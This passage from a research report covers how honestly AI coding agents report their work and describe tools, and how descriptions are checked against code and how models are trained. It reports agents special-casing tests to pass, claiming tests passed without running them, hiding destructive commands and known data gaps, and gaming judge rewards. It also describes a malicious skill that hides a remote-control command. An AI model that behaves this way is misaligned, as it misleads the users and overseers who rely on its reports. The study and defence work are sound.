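Other studies found much less misreporting, partly because they looked for more obvious errors. Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, tested 14 combinations of model and harness on six small coding scenarios, three times each. A program compared each agent's final message with its command log and counted three errors:

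- claiming that tests passed without running any
- running a destructive command without mentioning it
- editing files and then saying almost nothing

Most combinations made none of these errors in 18 runs, but Gemini CLI made at least one error in each of five runs, and Claude Code did in two. Most combinations also never reported a job as done after taking a shortcut, although Codex and Gemini CLI did so twice in 12 runs.

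These results are compatible with a rate of 37%. The agent that reported "Done" after pushing to the wrong repository had run its tests, so it would have passed Parikh's check. The samples are also small, and even 18 runs without an error are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 15%.

Parikh found larger differences when a user insisted on something that the project's documentation contradicted. Codex went along without mentioning the contradiction in all six runs, while Claude Code never went along silently. Gemini 3.5 Flash went along silently in three of six runs in Gemini CLI but in all six in another harness, OpenCode. A model's error rate may therefore change when it runs in different software.

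*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) tested whether agents disclose their own cheating. The tasks came from an existing benchmark in which an agent can pass the visible tests only by cheating, because either one expected result is wrong or the tests contradict each other. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180 tasks (21.7%), Opus 5.5 passed 5 of 180, and Haiku 5.5 passed 2 of 120. They passed by adding a special case to the code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

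Ghosh also ran some tasks with a notice that an AI reviewer would read the transcript, and the model cheated nine times in these runs, bringing the total to 55. After each cheat, Ghosh asked the model for a final report on what it had changed, why, and anything the user should know. The model named the special case in every report. An AI judge that read only these reports caught all 55 cheats, as did one that read the full record.

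Without that request, disclosure was rare. Sonnet mentioned its special case in none of 47 cheats, Opus in none of five, and Haiku in two of three. Sonnet and Opus usually made no false report because they mostly wrote no visible text before submitting their work.

Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, also disclosed its failures in all 36 runs on other impossible tasks. It reported failure in 23 runs, and in the other 13 it reported that it was done but disclosed the problem. In nine of those 13 it had edited a test and reported the edit, but a researcher who saw only its actions would have counted those nine as lies.

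Ghosh's request invites disclosure, and agents may disclose less in a report written to please its reader. All three larger models come from Anthropic. The cheating was also easy to reduce by changing the prompt. Sonnet cheated on 22 of 60 tasks with the ordinary prompt, on six when the prompt included "This session is recorded." and on one when it prohibited special-casing tests.

In a later pilot, Sonnet had to write a report file as part of each task. In five of 40 runs, it wrote that the tests had passed when it had not yet run them. The tests then failed, and Sonnet corrected the report every time. A model that writes a tool's description before finishing the code could make the same mistake, but it might not have a failed test to prompt a correction.

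### Flaws that models can name but leave out

Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Are "Insecure" Reporters*, studied reports that hide a flaw important enough to change the reader's conclusion. In one of their eight scenarios, a model receives a log in which an agent ran a query and then a broader one. The tool accepted the broader query but never returned a result. The user asks a question that only the broader query can settle. To answer accurately, the model would have to say that the data isn't available yet.

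Rocchia (2026), in *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, repeated this scenario with a newer model and summarised the original results from Huang and colleagues. In the original study, GPT-5.5 omitted the problem in 59% of its ordinary answers. In the other 41%, it mentioned the problem but still answered from the old data. But when Huang and colleagues asked whether any tool call had left data missing, it identified the gap every time.

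Rocchia's model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also identified the gap in all 110 logs when asked directly. The table shows its answers to the user's question in 100 of those logs.

| Instruction | Omits the gap | Mentions it but answers from old data | Reports that the answer isn't available |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73 | 25 | 2 |
| "Be honest in your response." | 9 | 83 | 8 |

An AI judge sorted the answers. Rocchia's own labels matched the judge's in 46 of 48 cases on whether an answer mentioned the gap at all. They matched less often on the last column, so its small numbers are uncertain.

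Whether these omissions were dishonest depends on what the reader needed and what the model had detected. The reader clearly needed to know about the missing data, because the question depends on it. It is harder to tell whether the model had detected that the data was missing when it answered.

The direct question doesn't settle this, because it may have prompted the model to recheck the log. Every log in the reported check also had a gap, so a model could have answered correctly by always saying yes. GPT-5.6 Sol probably wasn't just agreeing, because Rocchia also made a version of each log in which the broader query returned, and none of the model's 400 answers about those logs falsely claimed that data was missing.

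The honesty instruction is better evidence because omissions fell from 73 to nine even though it adds no facts and doesn't mention missing data. The model could evidently find the gap without being told what to look for. A five-word request would probably not have changed so many answers if the model had been determined to hide the gap, so a weak habit of disclosure explains the results better than an intention to deceive.

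In a separate condition tested by Rocchia, the model had to add a structured record to its answer and either list unresolved items or declare that there were none. It falsely declared that there were none in 70 of 100 logs. However, the record never mentioned the gap when the answer had omitted it, so the model may simply have kept the two consistent.

Rocchia didn't check whether the model's visible reasoning mentioned the gap, or test whether the model disclosed it less often when doing so had a downside. Either test could have provided stronger evidence of dishonesty. Rocchia also ran the model at low reasoning effort, and it might have mentioned the gap more often if it had reasoned for longer.

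### What Anthropic's system cards measure

In one of Anthropic's tests, a model must summarise a coding session in which tests fail and features are missing. Sonnet 4.6 wrote dishonest summaries 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Fable 5 and 3.7% for Opus 4.8. The blog Digital Applied (2026) gives these figures from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, the document in which the company publishes its tests of that model.

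That is a large improvement, but the test uses sessions with known failures and checks whether the model admits them. The figure of about 4% therefore doesn't measure how often these models' work reports contain a false claim. The agent that reported "Done", by contrast, had passed all its tests and had to notice for itself that something was wrong.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers the general honesty of Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. In an automated audit, the model was less likely than earlier ones to claim falsely that it had completed a task. But it was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. If a developer asked it, in standing instructions, to make claims it knew to be false, it more often complied when it judged the claims fairly harmless. This is a concern for tool documentation because a developer could ask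 for a flattering description and the model might judge that it would do little harm.

The audit results may also not carry over to ordinary use, because the models could be less honest when they don't suspect a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's analysis of its models' internals during audits. In 35% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.1 and 43% for the later Mythos 5.2, the analysis linked a choice by the model to treating the situation as a test. Anthropic says little about how this changed the models' behaviour, as cheema points out.

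Anthropic mostly compares its own models with each other, so its comparisons don't help much in choosing between companies. Parikh's coding scenarios cost about two dollars per combination of model and harness, so anyone could repeat that comparison for each new release, preferably with more runs.

### From one finished task to every future call

A work report concerns one past task, so a claim such as "All 225 tests passed" can be checked against the log. A tool description makes a claim about every future call, including calls with inputs that the model that wrote it never tried.

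An accurate report can therefore turn into a false description. In another case that Yang and colleagues examined, an agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the program it was supposed to work with. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent told the user that the plugin should start normally. The plugin hung as soon as the user tried it. The agent could have accurately reported that the plugin started with the stand-in, but its claim also covered the real program.

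Some claims in work reports read like tool descriptions. One agent reported that a function "filters out" certain sessions before displaying a list. The code contained the filter and the tests passed, but the function skipped the filter under one condition. Claims that code works under conditions it doesn't handle made up 71 of the 339 claims in Yang and colleagues' study (20.9%). They probably make up a larger share of the errors in tool descriptions, which mainly state what the code will do.

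Errors in a tool description are also harder to correct than errors in a report to a user. The user whose pull request still showed conflicts could ask the agent what had happened, but a calling agent normally can't question the author model, and each new caller reads the same error. The description should therefore include any important limits on the author model's testing, such as never having run the tool against the real service.

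Most research on work reports checks only the claims that a report makes, so it is less informative about undeclared side effects. The best evidence on omissions comes from Parikh's count of unmentioned destructive commands, the cheats that Ghosh's models didn't volunteer, and the unanswered query. In the last two cases, the models disclosed far more when asked. Someone who asks an agent to describe what a tool does hasn't asked it to list the side effects, so the low rates of unprompted disclosure are the better guide to what the description will leave out.

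## How to check a description against the code

A model may leave a side effect out of a tool's description even when it could name it if asked, so someone other than that model needs to compare the description with the code. The full check has six steps. The published PDF converter whose description calls the conversion local is a good example.

1. Collect the description. Start the server and save the list of tools it returns, because a calling agent sees exactly this text. Include the names, input formats and annotations.
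2. Gather all the code the tool can reach. Begin with the function that runs when an agent calls the tool, follow its calls into helper functions and outside libraries, and note each library's version.
3. List the effects. For every change, transfer and cost, write down the file and line responsible. In the converter, one line sends the contents of the PDF to an upload address.
4. Compare in both directions. Look for every effect in the description and for every claim in the code. The converter fails both ways, because the description omits the upload and the conversion isn't local.
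5. Run the tool in a sandbox with varied inputs and record what it does. The converter's log should show an outgoing transfer about as large as the PDF.
6. Settle disagreements. If the reading, the log and the reviewers differ, go back to the line of code or log entry in dispute. Then correct the description or the code, and check the new version again.

A reviewer should finish the list of effects before rereading the description. Someone who has just read "local" may skim past the upload.

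### How DCIChecker works

Shi and colleagues built DCIChecker to automate every step except running the tool. It searches a server's Python code for the four usual ways of registering a tool and extracts each tool's name, input format and description. It then assembles a "code bundle" with three parts:

- the function that runs when an agent calls the tool;
- the project's own helper functions, up to three levels of calls deep;
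- a list of sensitive calls, such as network requests, file deletions and system commands, with their inputs where the program can work them out.

Following calls only three levels deep misses little of the project's own code. In data on 9,975 tools, about 85% of the call chains ended within two levels. At the third level, only 4.7% of further calls led to more project code, but 43.3% led to outside libraries, which the bundle leaves out.

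DCIChecker found 7,562 sensitive calls in 4,479 tools. Nearly half were network requests, and another third read settings from the environment, where programs often keep passwords. If a tool computes an address only when it runs, the bundle contains a placeholder for that address, so the checker may detect that the tool sends data but not where.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 then receives the description and the bundle twice, once with a prompt to judge whether they are consistent and once with a prompt to judge whether they are inconsistent. Each answer includes a reason and, for a mismatch, a subtype. If the two labels agree, DCIChecker accepts them. If they differ, even only on the subtype, a third prompt instructs the model to arbitrate. The model must review the code and description itself before weighing the two earlier reasons.

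Shi and colleagues tested the prompts on 400 real tools, of which 197 had a mismatch. Precision is the share of flagged tools that had a mismatch, and recall is the share of mismatched tools that the checker flagged. The counts for the single prompts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Method | Mismatches found | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is it consistent?" | 93 | 4 | 95.9% | 47.2% |
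| "Is it inconsistent?" | 197 | 53 | 78.8% | 100% |
| Both, with arbiter | 192 | 8 | 96.0% | 97.5% |

A developer who only asks a model whether a description matches the code could miss about half of the mismatches. The two prompts gave different results for 153 of the 400 tools (38%), so the arbiter decided many of the cases.

Artificial mismatches are much easier to find. Shi and colleagues also created 280 of them by having a model alter accurate pairs and a person choose the best result. The consistency prompt alone caught 91.8% of them, almost double its recall on real tools. A checker tested only on planted errors will probably do worse in practice. Vague descriptions were the hardest subtype for the full system, which caught 26 of 40, compared with 119 of 120 undeclared side effects.

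Ordinary security scanners are a poor substitute for comparing a description with the code. Of the 197 real mismatches, Snyk's Agent Scan flagged 50, Bandit 34, MCP-Shield 21 and Semgrep five. A reimplementation of the method from Li and colleagues' survey of servers caught 90. The scanners look for dangerous code or malicious instructions, not for differences between the description and the code. Bandit flagged 31 of 40 artificial data leaks, but it examines only the code, so it would flag the same upload even if the description disclosed it.

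The comparison favours DCIChecker because 192 of the 197 mismatches came from tools it had already flagged. Mismatches it tends to miss had little chance of entering the test set, so its recall looks better than it is.

### What the accuracy means for a whole registry

To build the test set, Shi and colleagues randomly drew 200 tools that DCIChecker had flagged and 200 that it had passed as consistent. Two of the researchers labelled each tool, and a third settled disagreements. Eight of the flagged tools had accurate descriptions, and five of the passed tools had a mismatch.

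Half of this sample consists of flagged tools, but in the full collection DCIChecker flagged only 1,907 of 17,030 tools (11.2%) and passed 15,123. Each passed tool in the sample therefore represents about 76 tools, while each flagged one represents fewer than ten. Scaling up the errors gives a different recall:

- mismatches among the flagged tools: 1,907 × 192/200 ≈ 1,831
- mismatches among the passed tools: 15,123 × 5/200 ≈ 378
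- all mismatches: 1,831 + 378 = 2,209, or 13.0% of 17,030
- recall: 1,831 / 2,209 ≈ 83%

So about 13% of the tools have a mismatch, and DCIChecker finds about 83% of those mismatched tools, not 97.5%. Its precision stays at 96.0% because precision depends only on the tools it flags.

The calculation assumes that both samples are random and that the human labels are correct. It also depends on only five missed mismatches in a sample of 200. The 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 1.1% to 5.7%, which would put the recall between 68% and 92%. Shi and colleagues don't mention hiding DCIChecker's verdicts from the people who labelled the tools. If the labellers knew that a tool had passed, they may have looked less carefully for problems.

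The inconsistency prompt would do much worse alone, so the method needs the arbiter to be usable on a large registry. Only eight accurate tools were in the flagged half of the sample, so at least 45 of the prompt's 53 false alarms came from the passed half. Scaled to the full collection, the prompt would raise at least 3,400 false alarms, and its precision would fall from 78.8% in the sample to below 40%.

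A pass from DCIChecker lowers the chance of a mismatch from about 13% to 2.5%, but an agent with 40 tools that had all passed would still have one mismatched tool on average.

### Separate lists of capabilities

DCIChecker relies on a model's overall judgement of the text and the code together. Wu and colleagues' system instead compares separate lists of a skill's declared and actual capabilities.

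To list the declared capabilities, a program applies fixed rules to the structured fields and Claude Opus 4.6 reads the prose. To list the actual capabilities, another rule-based program analyses the code and Opus reads the instructions in SKILL.md. The Python analysis follows data from a source, such as a stored password, through any conversions to a destination, such as a network request. The analysis of JavaScript and shell scripts is simpler and covers one file at a time, so it misses the connection when one file reads a password and another sends it out.

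The system accepts a capability reported by Opus only if Opus can quote a supporting passage from the skill. This rule removed 5.7% of the capabilities Opus reported. For capabilities found in code, the system also records the file and line so a reviewer can find the evidence.

Two people checked 150 of the reported deviations without seeing the system's intent labels. Both reached a definite answer on 122, and the evidence supported 87.7–97.5% of these, depending on how one counts 12 cases where they chose different capabilities. Two AI judges were harsher on another sample of 69 mostly malicious skills, where Gemini 3.1 Pro upheld 73.7% of the claimed capabilities and GPT-OSS 120B upheld 48.5%. The system's estimated recall is 65–70%, so it also misses about a third of what it should find.

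Fixed rules can still catch harmful code that a model labels safe. One skill for editing presentations declared only file access, but a single line in a large JavaScript file decoded and ran a hidden command, giving a remote computer control of the user's machine and retrying every 30 seconds. Opus 4.6 labelled the skill safe even when given the list of capabilities. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did too, reasoning that the skill needed to decode and run code for its "core functionality". The system flagged the skill only because a fixed rule treats that combination as high-risk and overrides the model.

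In a test on 906 skills, 404 of them malicious, Opus alone caught 69% of the malicious ones, and the system with the lists and the override caught 93%. The test measured detection of attacks rather than of inaccurate descriptions, but both require noticing what the code does.

Reading the code has limits that neither design removes. A program can choose which function to call while it runs, download more code, or build a command from scrambled text. Wu and colleagues' analysis misses most code that does this, and they suggest running such code in a sandbox as a next step. An outside library may also send usage statistics without any sign of it in the project's own code. Nor can the code show what a remote service does with the data it receives.

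### Tests that run the code

Some errors are hard to spot by reading because the relevant line is far from the description. *CASCADE* (Kiecker, Sparka and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of startsWithAny, a Java function that checks whether a text begins with any of several others. Its documentation, in a widely used library, claimed that it ignored capitalization. It didn't, but this was hard to see because the comparison happens several calls deeper in the code. When the researchers asked GPT-4.1 mini about the documentation and the code, it usually found nothing wrong.

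The program CASCADE has a model write tests from the documentation alone and runs them on the code. For startsWithAny, one test would check that "HELLO world!" starts with "hello", and the real function would fail it. The test could be wrong, so the model also writes a new version of the function from the documentation. CASCADE reports a problem only if the new version passes every test that the original passes and at least one that the original fails. In open-source projects it found 13 previously unknown inconsistencies, and developers have since fixed ten.

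CASCADE also reports no problem if its tests still don't compile after three repair attempts, or if they all pass because none covers the faulty behaviour. A clean result is therefore weak evidence that a description is accurate. Tests written from documentation are also better at catching false claims than omissions. If a description doesn't mention an upload, nothing in it would lead the model to test for one.

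*METAMON* (Lee, An and Yoo, 2025) works in the opposite direction. An existing test generator runs a Java function and records what it returns, and a model then judges whether each recorded result fits the documentation. In one example, a planted bug makes a function return the package name "ine" instead of "line". *METAMON* asks the model whether the result is right, then asks again with the test reversed, and repeats each question five times. A reliable model should give opposite answers to the two versions.

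METAMON had a precision of 0.72 and a recall of 0.48 on 9,482 tests, half of which had wrong results from planted bugs. A stricter threshold raised precision to 0.93 but cut recall to 0.20. If only 13% of the results had been wrong, the looser threshold's error rates would have given a precision of about 0.28.

These scores are mostly of historical interest because Lee and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which made confident mistakes such as accepting that one half is less than one third. A current model would do better, but the tests mainly check returned values, so they would still miss side effects such as query_user_profile's update to last_access.

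*ToolFuzz* (Milev, Balunović et al., 2025) tests a tool's description by giving it to an agent that uses the tool. One part of ToolFuzz generates many inputs, keeps those that crash the tool, and has a model turn them into realistic user requests. If the agent then makes a call that crashes, the description has probably left out a restriction. For example, one map-search tool rejected requests of 100 characters or more, but its description didn't mention the limit.

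The other part of ToolFuzz looks for wrong answers by giving the agent several requests with the same meaning. For example, the agent asked the map tool for grocery stores near San Jose and got no results, but a request for a supermarket returned ten. In the paper's example code, the tool searches for buildings only if the request contains one of four terms, including "supermarket", and otherwise searches for natural features. ToolFuzz reports a set of requests only if the calls differ, the results differ, and the answer disagrees with a model's prediction.

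Milev and colleagues checked the reported wrong answers by hand. Of 1,156 reports, 622 were real and 534 (46%) were false alarms. That rate is too high to let the reports block a release automatically, although two simpler methods had false-alarm rates above 90%. The tests used GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, so the rates may be different with current models.

ToolFuzz is best at finding missing instructions. In one case it found, an agent searched PubMed, a database of medical papers, for work from 2020 and got a paper from 2024 because the tool's description didn't give the date format. Adding the format fixed the search. But a tool that answers correctly and also uploads the request would pass every ToolFuzz check.

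### Effect logs and untested inputs

The test can find undeclared side effects only if it records what the tool does as well as what it returns. The sandbox from the proposed test of author models already records both, and it can serve as a release check if it also logs reads of stored passwords.

The log is most useful alongside the list of effects from the code:

| In the code? | In the log? | What to do |
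|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Check that the description mentions the effect |
| Yes | No | Look for an input that triggers it, and disclose it if a caller could |
| No | Yes | Search the libraries and downloaded code for the cause, and disclose it |

If an effect is in neither, the tool may still have it. Suppose a tool uploads data on 1% of calls. A test of 100 random calls would miss the upload 37% of the time, and a 95% chance of seeing it would require 299 calls. These figures assume that the test inputs resemble real ones. If the tool uploads only files larger than 10 megabytes and every test file is smaller, no number of calls will reveal the upload.

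A reviewer can reduce the gap by using the code to choose test inputs. If the code checks a file's size before the upload, the tests should include files above and below the limit. Triggers may also depend on the date, the operating system, an optional setting or a previous call. A malicious tool could even check for signs of a sandbox and run harmlessly inside one. A report of the check should therefore include the conditions tested as well as the result.

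### Contracts that a computer can check

A proof can cover the inputs that tests leave out. The developer writes a contract, which is an exact statement of what the code must do, and a program called a proof checker confirms that the code satisfies it. A contract for a truly read-only version of query_user_profile might be:

For every user ID and every database D, if the tool runs on D and leaves the database as D′, then D′ = D.

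The real tool breaks this contract because it changes last_access. An accurate contract would require D′ to equal D except for that user's last_access field, which must contain the current time. This statement rules out every other change to the database, including ones the reviewer never thought of, but it doesn't cover uploads unless the contract also describes the network.

Contracts like this used to take too much work for most software. Verifying the core of one operating system, seL4, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries.

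A proof covers only the properties stated in its contract, which may be narrow. For example, Anthropic's proof for one library shows that certain single-threaded test programs can't crash with a memory error on inputs up to a set size. A program can satisfy that contract and still upload every file it opens, so a tool description that cited such a proof to call the tool "formally verified as secure" would be overclaiming.

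Someone also has to decide what the contract should require. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* points out that if people write a specification for every codebase, the work grows with the number of codebases. For certain kinds of task, it proposes that people define once how to generate the specifications. MCP's readOnlyHint might suit this approach. A registry could define "changes nothing" once, then require a proof of it from every tool that sets the field to true. The registry would first need a precise model of files, databases and outside services, which is probably the hardest part.

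### Whether the prose matches the contract

A calling agent normally reads the description, not the contract, and the two could disagree even if the proof is perfect. The description might also be true but useless. *Beyond Correctness* (Jiang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) studies both problems in documentation for ACL2, a system for writing functions and proving things about them.

Jiang and colleagues call a true statement about a function attributable if it would be false for at least one other function with the same declared inputs and return type. One of their examples is a function that encodes a list of characters. "The result is a list of characters" is provably true but not attributable, because the declared return type already guarantees it. "Encoding an empty list yields an empty list" is attributable, because another function with the same types could return a non-empty list.

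Models often write true statements that fail this test. Each of three models wrote at least one for about a third of the functions. The share of false statements fell from 39.7% for a small Qwen model to 2.0% for the stronger GPT-5.6-terra, while the share of provably true but uninformative statements fell only from 8.5% to 5.3%.

A reviewer can apply the same test to a vague tool description, such as "Process some data", by trying to think of a different tool with the same name and inputs for which the description would be false.

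Jiang and colleagues' system, DocAuth, also checks the translation into prose:

1. A model reads the function and proposes formal statements about it.
2. ACL2 tries to prove each statement, and the system looks for another function that would make it false.
3. A model turns each statement that passes into an English sentence.
4. In a separate call, a model translates the sentence back into a formal statement without seeing the original one.
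5. The system repeats the checks on the new statement and publishes the sentence only if it passes.

Claude Sonnet 5, which had not helped write the sentences, then interpreted them afresh. It confirmed 94.7% of DocAuth's sentences as true and attributable, compared with 82.9% when the system checked only for truth. But Claude could see the function's code and may have used it to fill in what a sentence left out. When it saw only the function's name, inputs and declared types, the figure fell to 75.7%. In just 52.7% of cases, it both confirmed the sentence and recovered a statement provably equivalent to the one DocAuth had attached to it.

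The restricted view is closer to what the calling agent sees, so 52.7% is the more relevant figure for tools. A proof attached to a sentence is less useful if a reader may take the sentence to mean something else. Checkers should therefore interpret a description without seeing the code before comparing it with the contract.

DocAuth is fairly cheap, with median model fees of about five cents per function. But Jiang and colleagues tested it only on functions that don't read or change outside state, which excludes most tools agents use to take actions. They also acknowledge that their rechecks don't replace human judgement of what a sentence means. For an action tool, a person should at least read the contract alongside the description and check that every exception in one appears in the other.

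### Checkers from the same model family

If Claude writes a tool and its description, it may miss the same problem when it checks them. Claude is likely to be used often for both tasks, since Claude Code was the main assistant on most of the AI-assisted servers in Stein's data and DCIChecker uses a Claude model.

Wu and colleagues' results are consistent with a model somewhat favoring its own earlier output. The share of claims upheld rose from 61.1% to 68.9% when they added a third AI judge, Opus 4.6, which had extracted many of the capabilities. This implies that Opus upheld about 84% of the claims, more than either of the other judges. However, the other two judges' rates differed by 25 percentage points, so Opus may simply be more lenient.

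Jiang and colleagues' data also contain a hint that a model acting as judge prefers its own sentences, though the pattern isn't consistent. They had GPT-5.6-terra judge whether sentences by three models described something specific to the function. It accepted 89% of its own sentences but only 79% of those by DeepSeek's model, although Claude Sonnet 5 later confirmed nearly the same share of each (53.7% and 52.5%). But among sentences that had already passed a proof check, GPT-5.6-terra accepted 80% of its own and 83% of DeepSeek's.

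Using a different developer's model doesn't guarantee independence either, since models learn from much of the same public code and documentation. The presentation skill fooled two Claude models, and Wu and colleagues don't report whether Gemini would have caught it. Effect logs and fixed rules are more independent because they don't rely on a model's opinion of what the code is for.

A direct experiment would have models from two developers each write the same set of tools and then check all the descriptions. People would label the real mismatches using the code and the sandbox logs. If each model missed more errors in its own tools than the other model did, shared blind spots would be the likely cause. No published study of tool descriptions appears to have done this.

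## How to train models to document their code honestly

A check catches a wrong description only after a model has written it. Training could make the model less likely to write one, if honest documentation earns more reward than the alternatives.

### What training rewards now

Developers train coding models partly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, each attempt receives a score called a reward, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. For code, the reward often depends on whether the program passes its tests. Yang and colleagues point out that current rewards may favour correct code and answers that sound finished, while faithful reporting is harder to measure. The tests for a PDF converter don't cover its description, so the model gets the same reward even if the description doesn't mention that the converter uploads files.

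Honest behaviour may survive training that doesn't reward it, but it becomes unreliable. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) started with a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, that already admitted many of its failures on arithmetic puzzles. They then trained it 20 separate times, rewarding only correct solutions. The resulting models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but admitted between 26% and 90% of their failures. The average admission rate changed little, from 68% before training to 63% after.

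Much of this variation was chance. In the most extreme of eight tests, Feng and colleagues continued training ten times from the same saved state, changing only the random sampling of later attempts. The final admission rates ranged from 11% to 88%. Smaller tests with two other model families, Gemma and Phi, showed no such spread. Still, a developer whose model writes honest descriptions today can't assume that the next training run will keep them honest.

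An explicit rule made behaviour much more consistent. Feng and colleagues also taught the model to begin some answers with "Thanks for the question." The phrase's frequency after training ranged from 0% to 90% when nothing determined which answers should have it. When a marker in the prompt determined this, 19 of 20 runs still followed the rule perfectly at the end. A comparable rule for tools might require every tool whose code sends data out to have a sentence about that data in its description.

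A model trained with another model as its judge may learn to write whatever scores well. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes training a model to simulate the environments agents work in. Given an agent's command, the model predicts what the terminal, website or MCP tool would return, and a judge scores the prediction from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factuality and consistency. The model learned to insert assurances like "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" and to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions. Its scores rose without its predictions becoming more accurate.

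A tool description is also a prediction of what a tool will do, so a judge of descriptions could reward the same kind of assurance. The result might look like the published tool that claimed to run database queries "safely". Yang and colleagues cite an older example from SALMON, a method for training assistants. An assistant trained this way added remarks that its own answers were helpful or perfect, so its developers added a rule against judging its own performance.

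### Four possible rewards

A developer who wants to reward honest documentation directly has at least four options.

| Reward | What earns it | How a model could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's rating | Another model rates the description highly | Add assurances and details that the judge won't check |
| Regeneration | A model can rebuild the code from the description | Copy the code into the description, or use shorthand that only the rebuilding model understands |
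| Effect log | The description matches the effects that a sandbox recorded | List every conceivable effect, or hide effects from the test |
| Separate admission | A second text accurately lists the description's faults | Leave the faults in the description and admit them only in the second text |

A judge costs little to run and can rate any part of a description, including how vague it is, but a model can game it by putting praise in its output. *Qwen-AgentWorld* reduced this gaming in three ways. For some tasks, a program checked whether the prediction was right. Where only one answer was correct, the judge had to look for an exact match, so praise couldn't raise the score. The judge also saw only the prediction and not the model's reasoning, which might have contained praise.

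The reward combined the judge's scores and the program's checks in a ratio of nine to one, which may give the checks too little weight. If the ratio is a simple weighting, raising the judge's average score by one point adds 4.5 to the total reward, while a correct result adds only 2.5. A program can check many of the claims that tool descriptions make about effects, so its checks should probably count for more there.

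The judge may also need training. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites a case in which a judge of code, rewarded only for its verdicts, learned to give the more common verdict without testing the code. If about 13% of descriptions have a mismatch, as in the earlier estimate for MCP tools, a judge that approves everything is right about 87% of the time.

Regeneration, which means rebuilding a function from its docstring, penalises omissions that a judge might miss. Eghbali and colleagues used it to revise docstrings, not to train a model, but a successful rebuild could also serve as a training reward. However, if the same model writes the docstring and rebuilds the function, as in their method, training could produce docstrings that make sense only to that model. The docstrings could also omit anything the model can work out from the rest of the source file.

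Having models from other developers rebuild the code from the description alone would close both loopholes. A length limit would prevent the author model from copying its code into the description. Because unit tests mostly miss side effects, the reward should also depend on whether the original and rebuilt tools produce the same effect log.

The effect log is the hardest of these standards to dispute because it records what the tool did. But if training rewards the model for its code and description together, the model could raise its score by changing the code. It might write code that delays an upload until after the test, or that creates nine harmless temporary files, so that a description omitting only the upload still covers 90% of the logged effects. Developers can remove this incentive by scoring descriptions of code that the model can no longer change. They would also need separate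 tests for overclaimed functions, the most common mismatch in published tools, because the log is little help in detecting them.

### Why coverage needs a precision term

Suppose a PDF converter has two side effects, saving a file and uploading the PDF. The author model can choose from 20 effects that such a tool might have. The last column combines coverage C and precision P into one score, F1 = 2CP / (C + P).

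| Description | Coverage | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions only the saved file | 50% | 100% | 0.67 |
| Mentions both effects | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Lists all 20 | 100% | 10% | 0.18 |

If the reward is coverage alone, the list of 20 gets the same reward as the accurate description. The list is also safer when the model may be wrong about what its code does, because an extra warning can raise coverage but never lower it. Training would therefore favour the full list. The full list scores worst if the reward is F1 instead.

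A simpler formula lets the developer decide how sure the model should be before it mentions an effect. Give the description 1 point for each effect it correctly mentions, subtract λ (lambda) points for each one it invents, and give nothing for an omission. If the model thinks an effect has probability p, mentioning it earns on average

p − λ(1 − p)

which is positive when p is greater than λ / (1 + λ). With λ = 1, the model should mention effects that are more likely than not. With λ = 1/4, it should mention anything with a probability above 20%, which may suit uploads and deletions. With λ = 0, the formula again rewards coverage alone, and the model should mention everything. An invented safeguard, such as an audit log that doesn't exist, needs a large λ because it makes a tool look safer than it is.

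Models learn to raise false alarms when they are rewarded for it. In *Honesty Is a Race*, coding models called correct programs buggy when the payoffs were lopsided enough. The paper also cites a study in which models trained to fix bugs, with unit tests as the only reward, began to invent bugs in correct code. In another cited study, training meant to stop a model from agreeing with everything raised the share of true statements it called false from 38.5% to 51.5%.

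### Training models to confess

In late 2025, Manas Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-5 to write a "confession" after its main answer. *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, in the Center for AI Safety's ML Safety Newsletter, describes the method. In a quarter of the training, GPT-5 did a task and then reported in the confession whether it had complied with OpenAI's safety policy. A separate model judged only whether the report was accurate. GPT-5 earned the same reward for accurately admitting a violation as for accurately reporting that there was none.

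In a later post that Willison (2026) quotes, the OpenAI researchers compare this to an anonymous tip line. Unlike someone who calls a real tip line, the model can turn itself in and still keep what it gained from the bad behaviour.

Keeping the rewards separate matters because otherwise a model could lose reward by confessing. Suppose a shortcut earns a model 1 point and an accurate confession earns 0.5. If confessing cancelled the first reward, the honest model would end up with 0.5, while a model that said nothing would keep 1 unless someone caught it. With separate rewards, the honest model gets 1.5.

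The researchers tested GPT-5 in situations designed to provoke misbehaviour, such as questions about obscure facts and problems it could solve only by cheating. After the training, it was much more likely to confess. The ML Safety Newsletter reports that every observed failure to confess came from confusion rather than an attempt to hide something.

That is reassuring about the model's intentions, but it also shows a limit of the method. A model can't confess that its code sends usage statistics through an outside library if it hasn't detected this. Confession training would help most with side effects that the model can name when asked but leaves out of the description. To report effects it missed, the model needs the effect log.

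OpenAI's method rewards the confession without changing the main answer, so a tool's description could stay wrong even when the confession corrects it, and the calling agent would see only the description. A developer would have to add the admitted effects to the published description, preferably without reducing the author model's reward. The ML Safety Newsletter warns that confessions may become less reliable if developers use them to train away bad behaviour, because this favours both models that hide the behaviour and models that avoid it.

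*Split Personality Training* (2026) separates honesty from ordinary work even further. The honest "personality" is in an adapter, a set of extra weights that is switched off while the model does its main task. Training the adapter therefore can't make the model worse at coding. Confession training might, because it changes the weights that the model normally uses. An author model could write a tool with the adapter off, then list the tool's effects with it on. But the adapter can't make the tool's original description more honest, because the model writes that description with the adapter off.

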